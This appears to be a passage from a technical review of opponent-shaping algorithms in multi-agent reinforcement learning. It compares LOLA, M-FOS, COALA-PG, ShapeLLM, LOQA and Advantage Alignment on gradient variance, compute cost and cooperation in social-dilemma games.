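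Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) reduced memory use further in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*. Standard software computes second derivatives by running reverse mode over reverse mode. The order of differentiation does not change the result, so Kemaev and colleagues could instead run forward mode over reverse mode, which does not have to store the inner backward pass.

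The method was tested on language models with 57 to 306 million parameters and 2, 4 or 8 inner updates, using H100 GPUs and TPUv5p chips. It cut the memory for intermediate results by about 75% in 80% of the configurations and by more than 90% at best. Speed improved less, by a median of 12% and a maximum of 25% on GPUs.

None of these tests involved opponent shaping, but in one of them the outer parameters changed the inner learner's loss at every step, much as player 1's parameters change player 2's return. The method could therefore plausibly help LOLA. Zhao and colleagues suspected that memory limits had forced them to use small, noisy batches when POLA looked further ahead. If intermediate results took up nearly all of the memory, a 75% cut would allow batches four times as large, which would halve the noise.

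### LOLA with 200,000 learners

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, showed how fast LOLA can be without sampling. They simulated populations of 200,000 LOLA learners for thousands of steps "in a matter of seconds" on one RTX 3080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Every thousand steps involves 200 million LOLA updates.

The speed came from two simplifications. First, the learners played one-round games with two or three actions, for which Bouteiller and colleagues derived the exact LOLA gradient as a short matrix formula that needs no automatic differentiation. Second, they paired the whole population at random at each step and computed all the updates in one operation. They also built a slower version that uses automatic differentiation and could in principle extend to repeated games, but they did not test it on any.

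In Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both try, and catching a smaller hare alone. Naive populations ended up hunting hares, while LOLA populations all learned to hunt stags. In rock-paper-scissors, LOLA learners quickly settled on playing each action a third of the time, whereas naive learners split into three groups that each mostly played one action.

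LOLA did worse in Hawk-Dove, a game about sharing food in which two hawks injure each other. When one LOLA policy trained against itself, it settled on playing hawk 70% of the time. This is not an equilibrium, and both players receive a lower payoff than they would at the equilibrium. Bouteiller and colleagues compare this to the "arrogant" behaviour that Letcher and colleagues described. In the large population, the *average* policy did reach the equilibrium, but they attribute this to the random pairing. The gradients were exact throughout, so the failure in self-play cannot be due to too few samples.

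### The experiment that is missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have systematically increased either the batch size or the reasoning order of a shaping learner. Lauffer and colleagues report needing large batches but did not publish a scaling curve. Other recent work avoids the mixed derivative. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) differentiates through changes in the opponent's beliefs, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) uses a modified policy gradient.

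The IPD with one-round memory would suit the missing experiment, because exact derivatives are available for comparison. The experiment could vary the batch size from 64 games to about a million, the reasoning order from 1 to 3, and α from 0.03 to 1. For each setting, it would measure how far the sampled update is from the exact one and what the players eventually earn. It should also adjust β, the learner's own learning rate, for each batch size. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* found that training with larger batches progressed more slowly if the learning rate stayed fixed. α should not be adjusted along with β, because it also changes where the learners settle.

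If noise is the main obstacle, returns should improve steadily as batches grow and level off near the results with exact gradients. If the exact update itself causes the failures, larger batches should make the players fail more consistently. The runs with exact gradients would be worth doing first because they need little compute and would also show whether any α between 0.03 and 1 lets HOLA both converge and cooperate.

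### How far cheap computation could go

Faster computation looks most promising for order-1 learners in simulated games. In 2017, LOLA learned some reciprocity with only a few thousand games per update. If a simulator could play a million games per second, playing the games for 500 updates, with the undiscounted budget for a single batch, would take 38 seconds for second derivatives, 14 minutes for third derivatives and about 6 hours for fourth derivatives. With a discount factor of 0.96, fourth derivatives would take about 22 minutes. Better critics would reduce these times further, and more memory would allow larger batches.

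High reasoning orders may not be necessary, since order 2 did worse than LOLA in the 2017 IPD experiments. If that holds in other games, a learner can stop at second derivatives and avoid the higher ones, which require the most samples and computation.

The evidence against relying on more samples comes mainly from failures with exact gradients, which show what a learner would do with unlimited samples. The HOLA recursion that Willi and colleagues analysed generally does not converge in the Tandem game above α = 3/8, and Zhao and colleagues found that LOLA's success in the IPD depended on how they parameterised the policy. Larger batches would only bring a learner that uses sampled gradients closer to these results.

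Computation can still help with failures that larger batches cannot fix if the learner uses it to run a different algorithm. COLA and POLA each fixed some of these failures, but neither fixed them all.

Long games are harder to handle by adding samples and computation. Without discounting, doubling the horizon multiplies the variance of the mixed derivative by 16 and that of a third derivative by 32. A look-ahead in which errors keep growing is worse, because the computation it needs rises exponentially with the number of steps.

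The running-time estimates also assume that the learner has a simulator and an accurate copy of its opponent. Against a person or a deployed system, the learner can collect games only as fast as the opponent plays them. The opponent may also keep learning while the learner collects its batch. A batch of 75,000 games could then mix data from many versions of the opponent's policy, so a larger batch would reduce the noise but describe the current opponent less accurately.

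## Shaping methods that avoid higher-order derivatives

A LOLA learner uses the mixed second derivative to estimate how its own policy changes what its opponent learns. A learner can also estimate this with only first derivatives, either by watching the opponent learn or by working out how its own behaviour changes the value of the opponent's actions. Methods of this kind are often better than LOLA, but some fail where LOLA succeeds, and some still need heavy variance reduction. This suggests that derivative order is not the main source of noise.

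### Turning the opponent's learning into a game

Model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2022, places the original game inside a larger one, the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game works as follows:

1. The shaper chooses the policy it will use for the next batch of games.
2. The players play the batch.
3. The opponent updates its policy with its usual learning rule.
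4. The shaper observes either all the players' policies or a record of their games, and chooses again.

The shaper tries to maximise its total return over many such steps. It treats the opponent's update as part of the environment, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn which policies lead to updates that increase its return. The shaper doesn't need to know the opponent's learning rule or differentiate through it. It can also account for many future updates without multiplying a long chain of Jacobians.

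The cost moves to exploring the meta-game. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, bound the number of steps that a simplified version of M-FOS needs. Their version divides the space of policies into a grid and keeps a table with an entry for every combination of meta-state and meta-action. When the shaper observes past games, the bound is proportional to

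(|S||A|)²ⁿʰ (2√(|S||A|)/g + 1)^(|S||A|) / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions in the original game, n is the number of players, h is the length of the history, g is the grid spacing, and ε is the allowed error. The bound grows exponentially in the number of players, the length of the history and the size of the original game. Making ε ten times smaller takes 1,000 times as many steps, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average. The error from the grid shrinks only if the grid gets finer, no matter how many samples are taken.

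Fung and colleagues tested how learning time depends on history length in one-round matching pennies, where the formula predicts a 16-fold increase for each extra step. With histories of 2, 3 and 4 steps, learning took about 4,000, 65,000 and a million meta-episodes, as predicted. This was the only game small enough for their algorithm, and they still had to simplify the shaper's choices to fit the table in memory.

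The bound is a poor guide to M-FOS with neural networks, because they can generalise between similar histories. With one-round memory, the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) has five situations and two actions, so each extra round of history multiplies the bound by 10,000. Over a single 20-round game, the bound grows by a factor of 10⁸⁰, yet M-FOS has learned to shape opponents in the IPD. Still, the result shows that dropping the higher derivatives doesn't make shaping efficient in general.

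### COALA-PG and the batch problem

Meulemans and colleagues keep the meta-game but derive a different gradient for it, called COALA-PG (co-agent learning-aware policy gradients). Their shaper has one policy, a recurrent network that takes the whole history across many games as input, so it can detect changes in its opponent and adapt without a second network to choose new policies.

The difficulty is that opponents learn from batches. Suppose a naive opponent plays B games in parallel and then makes one update. An action by the shaper in one of these games affects the rest of that game directly. It also affects the opponent's update, and through it every later game in all B parallel sequences. COALA-PG therefore multiplies the score of each action by

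(1/B) × (the rest of this game's return + the later returns of all B sequences)

and sums the result over every action in every sequence.

A simpler rule would credit each action only with later returns in its own sequence. With a batch of B = 64 sequences, that rule leaves out the effect of the opponent's update on the other 63, so it gives the current game about 64 times too much weight relative to shaping. One action changes the opponent's update by an amount proportional to 1/B, so averaging later returns over the batch instead of summing them would make the shaping signal vanish as the batch grows.

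Meulemans and colleagues prove that their gradient estimate is unbiased by applying the standard policy-gradient theorem to the game that includes the opponent's learning. The proof holds for the noisy, batch-based update that the opponent actually makes, so the estimate includes the sampling correction that LOLA-DiCE omits. But the proof covers only the formula with sampled returns, and in practice they use generalised advantage estimation, which can add bias when the critic is inaccurate.

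An unbiased first-order estimate can still be noisier than a second-order one. COALA-PG relies on the same kind of term as the sampling correction, which multiplies later returns by the scores of the whole batch. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, that correction was about seven times as noisy as the LOLA-DiCE estimate, even with a baseline. The noise arises because each action has only a small effect on a later update, which is hard to separate from everything else that affects returns.

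In these experiments, derivative order did not separate the methods that worked from those that failed. In the IPD with sampled games and recurrent policies, COALA-PG learners cooperated with one another after training in a mixed pool of naive learners and other shapers. Groups trained with M-FOS or with a rule that ignored batching ended up defecting, although neither rule uses higher derivatives. LOLA-DiCE, which does use them, behaved as it had with exact gradients, under which it cooperates when it looks only a few steps ahead. Meulemans and colleagues attribute the M-FOS failure to bias, since the rule gives too much weight to the current game.

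Against only naive opponents, COALA-PG learners first encouraged cooperation and then exploited it towards the end of the meta-episode, while M-FOS learners defected from the start. COALA-PG also earned more reward than earlier model-free methods in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game in which apples grow faster if someone cleans a polluted river. Each player can leave the cleaning to the other, or "zap" the other to freeze it for a while. Pairs of COALA-PG learners zapped each other less and shared the cleaning more evenly. These results come from five runs per method.

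### Shaping language-model agents

ShapeLLM, introduced in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapts the meta-game to language models. Shaper, a simplification of M-FOS, stores what it has learned about the opponent in the hidden state of a recurrent network. Transformers lack this recurrent state, so ShapeLLM puts the information in the prompt. The prompt contains the players' last moves and a running count of each outcome, such as how often both players cooperated. Using a count instead of the full history keeps the prompt from growing with every round.

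*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* uses gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about 2 billion parameters, for both players. Each trial consists of five parallel sequences of five games, with 20 rounds per game. A naive opponent updates with PPO after every game, while the shaper updates only at the end of the trial. Training changes only small adapter matrices and the critic's output layer. All training ran on one A100 GPU. The table gives average rewards per round after training.

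| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| IPD with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the last game, the shaper's highest payoff came from mutual cooperation. The other IPD result is surprising because the opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. It may not have learned this because it nearly always cooperated and so had little data on what defection earns. The players' policies stayed fixed during the final evaluation, so the scores do not show whether the opponent would have recovered with more training.

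Giving a naive learner a summary of past play did not produce the same exploitation, which suggests that optimising across the opponent's updates was necessary. Shaping also worked against opponents whose initial probability of cooperating was about 25%, 50% or 75%. The experiments used only one small model and two-action games with single-token actions. They show that shaping is possible at this scale without higher-order derivatives, but they include no LOLA learner for comparison.

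### Influencing the opponent's action values

Watching an opponent learn takes many games. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid this by assuming that the opponent already prefers actions with higher expected returns. LOQA stands for Learning with Opponent Q-Learning Awareness. Let Q₂(s, b) be player 2's expected return if it takes action b in state s. LOQA models player 2's policy as

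π₂(b | s) = exp Q₂(s, b) / Σ exp Q₂(s, b′),

where the sum runs over all its possible actions b′. Player 1 affects Q₂ through its later behaviour. If it starts to punish defection, defection becomes less valuable to player 2, and the model predicts less of it.

Player 1 can therefore differentiate the predicted policy with respect to its own parameters. Its update multiplies its advantage by two scores, its usual one and the derivative of log π₂. The second score replaces LOLA's shaping term and requires only the first derivative of Q₂, because the model skips the gradient step player 2 would have taken to learn the new values.

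LOQA's gradient estimate is still noisy. Aghajohari and colleagues argue that removing the second-order gradient lowers variance, but they also report that LOQA performed worse with a plain REINFORCE estimate of the derivative of Q₂, because that estimate's variance was too high. They instead used Loaded DiCE, which was built for higher-order derivatives. Its critic and its discounting of distant actions evidently help a first-order method too.

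LOQA trains much faster than POLA, the version of LOLA that measures changes in behaviour. In the Coin Game on a 3 × 3 grid, LOQA took 2 hours to train on an A100 GPU and POLA took 8. Pairs of LOQA learners earned 0.3 per round, close to the 0.35 that fully cooperative players would earn. Against an opponent that always defected, LOQA earned −0.05 and POLA −0.03.

The gap was wider on larger grids, where a player needs several moves to retaliate. Every LOQA run met the highest of three performance thresholds on grids up to 6 × 6, and two of three runs met it at 7 × 7. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. LOQA also reached each threshold at least ten times faster.

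This comparison somewhat favours LOQA. Aghajohari and colleagues set the highest threshold with LOQA's stronger results in mind, and they increased LOQA's batch size for these tests while keeping the published settings for POLA and M-FOS. A tenfold difference in speed is still hard to explain by tuning alone, since POLA must store and differentiate through a series of opponent updates and LOQA does not.

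### A product of advantages instead of a matrix

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplify LOQA further. They ignore the denominator in the opponent's predicted policy and estimate the derivative of Q₂ from player 1's own later actions. The whole shaping term then fits into a modified advantage:

A₁*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ (Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)) A₂(t).

A₁(t) and A₂(t) are the players' advantages in round t, and β is how strongly the opponent responds to differences in value. The sum in brackets measures how well things have gone for player 1 so far. Player 1 becomes more likely to take actions that benefit player 2 if things have gone well, and less likely if they have gone badly.

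LOLA's shaping term, α(∇₁∇₂V₂)∇₂V₁, shows how this replaces a matrix. The sampled mixed derivative pairs player 2's earlier scores with player 1's later ones and weights them by player 2's advantage. The other factor, ∇₂V₁, pairs player 2's scores with player 1's advantage. Multiplying the two factors takes inner products between player 2's scores. If scores for different actions and situations are perpendicular and have length 1, these inner products are 1 for matching pairs and 0 for all others, which leaves one advantage for each player and player 1's own score.

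Duque and colleagues prove a result of this form for LOLA under the assumption that player 2's scores are orthonormal (perpendicular to each other and of length 1). No real policy satisfies this exactly, because its scores in each situation average to zero and so cannot all be perpendicular. The theorem is therefore better as an explanation of why the methods are similar than as proof that they make the same update.

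The simplified IPD from the discussion of Loaded DiCE shows the mechanism. Player 1's only parameter is its tendency to copy player 2's previous move, and both players act at random. Ignoring what each player loses by cooperating, cooperating gives the other player 1 more than average, and defecting gives 1 less. If player 2 cooperates and player 1 copies it, both players' advantages are +1 and the score is +½, so the product is +½. If player 1 defects instead, player 2's advantage is −1 and the score is −½, so the product is still +½. The product is also +½ for either response when player 2 defects, so every combination pushes player 1 towards copying.

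With exact advantages and the full payoffs, Advantage Alignment's shaping estimate from one 150-round game has a standard deviation 0.45 times its average. For LOLA's mixed derivative, the ratio is about 2, so LOLA would need about 19 times as many games for the same relative precision. Most of this gap comes from products in which player 1 acts first, which Advantage Alignment never includes. Without them, LOLA would need only 1.8 times as many games. In this example, the noise depends much more on which pairs of actions the estimator includes than on its derivative order.

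The modified advantage does not contain player 2's parameters, so reparameterizing player 2's policy does not change player 1's shaping signal. The modified advantage also works with PPO, which Lauffer and colleagues avoided in Rational Policy Gradient because clipping might interfere with higher-order derivatives. Player 1 must estimate player 2's advantages, which requires knowing or inferring player 2's rewards. In a bargaining game, Duque and colleagues made both players' values public to keep the comparison with PPO fair, since Advantage Alignment would otherwise have benefited from using the opponent's value function.

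Advantage Alignment learned a policy close to tit-for-tat in the IPD and performed about as well as LOQA in the Coin Game. Its largest test was Commons Harvest Open, where seven agents pick apples that stop growing back if the agents pick too many. The best agent from 10 training runs had an average score of 1.63, compared with 0.94 for the best baseline. A typical run probably scored lower, and the baselines did not include another shaping method.

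### Advantage Alignment in a climate investment game

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* applies the method to InvestESG, a simulation in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. With more than two players, the shaping term sums the advantages of all the other players, so each player still needs only first derivatives. The default game has five companies and three investors and runs for 100 simulated years.

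*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* makes spending on climate mitigation 70 times as effective, because self-interested investment caused little harm under the default settings. This creates a social dilemma where each company prefers others to pay. Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including versions of PPO that rewarded investors for funding greener companies. Its agents spent less on mitigation but reached the same final climate risk. It also kept working as the number of agents grew to 10, while PPO agents trained on the sum of everyone's rewards did badly with more than two companies and two investors.

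Some of this success may come from errors in the critic. While policies are improving, a critic tends to lag behind and underestimate returns, which makes the average past advantage positive. The shaping term then adds a multiple of the other players' advantages to each player's own, much as if the players shared their rewards. This bias towards cooperation disappears once the critics are accurate. It cannot explain all of the success, because training directly on shared rewards did worse in larger groups. Still, the possible bias makes the result less reliable as evidence that the method estimates the shaping signal accurately.

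Advantage Alignment and PPO also differed in parameter sharing, not only in the update rule. Advantage Alignment used one set of parameters for all companies and another for all investors, whereas PPO used separate parameters because sharing made it perform worse.

### When both players shape

These methods do not stack predictions on one another, so they cannot diverge as higher-order LOLA does when its reasoning order rises. Each still models its opponent as simpler than a shaper, as the table shows.

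| Method | Opponent it models | Training when both players shape |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Any learner with a fixed update rule | Naive opponents at first, then gradually copies of itself |
| COALA-PG | A learner that updates on batches with a fixed rule | A mixed pool of naive learners and shapers |
| ShapeLLM | A naive learner | Not tested |
| LOQA | A player that favours actions with higher returns | Current and earlier copies of itself |
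| Advantage Alignment | A player that favours actions with higher returns | Both players use the same rule |

In experiments with COALA-PG, Meulemans and colleagues found that when they removed the naive learners from the pool, the remaining shapers could not escape mutual defection, even with exact gradients. A shaper learns how to influence others by watching them update during a meta-episode, but other shapers update only when the meta-episode ends. Shapers therefore never see each other learn, and don't discover that reciprocity increases their returns.

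A shaper learns from the naive learners in the pool to extort, meaning to reward cooperation just enough to keep an unequal share. When two extortionate shapers meet, they do better by moving towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues use the same account to explain LOLA. A LOLA learner that looks a few steps ahead shapes an imagined naive learner that still behaves much like the real opponent, so it learns both to extort and to cooperate. In 64 runs with exact gradients, LOLA pairs cooperated with short look-aheads but earned little with long ones, because each tried to extort the other. Adding a naive gradient to the update improved their returns.

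Duque and colleagues prove that Advantage Alignment's shaping term does not move players away from a Nash equilibrium, a guarantee that LOLA and COLA lack. But constant defection is one of the Nash equilibria in the IPD, so the guarantee does not determine which equilibrium two shapers will reach. It also does not ensure that their models of each other are correct. COLA optimizes for that directly, but it needs second derivatives, and it did not find an exact solution in the IPD.
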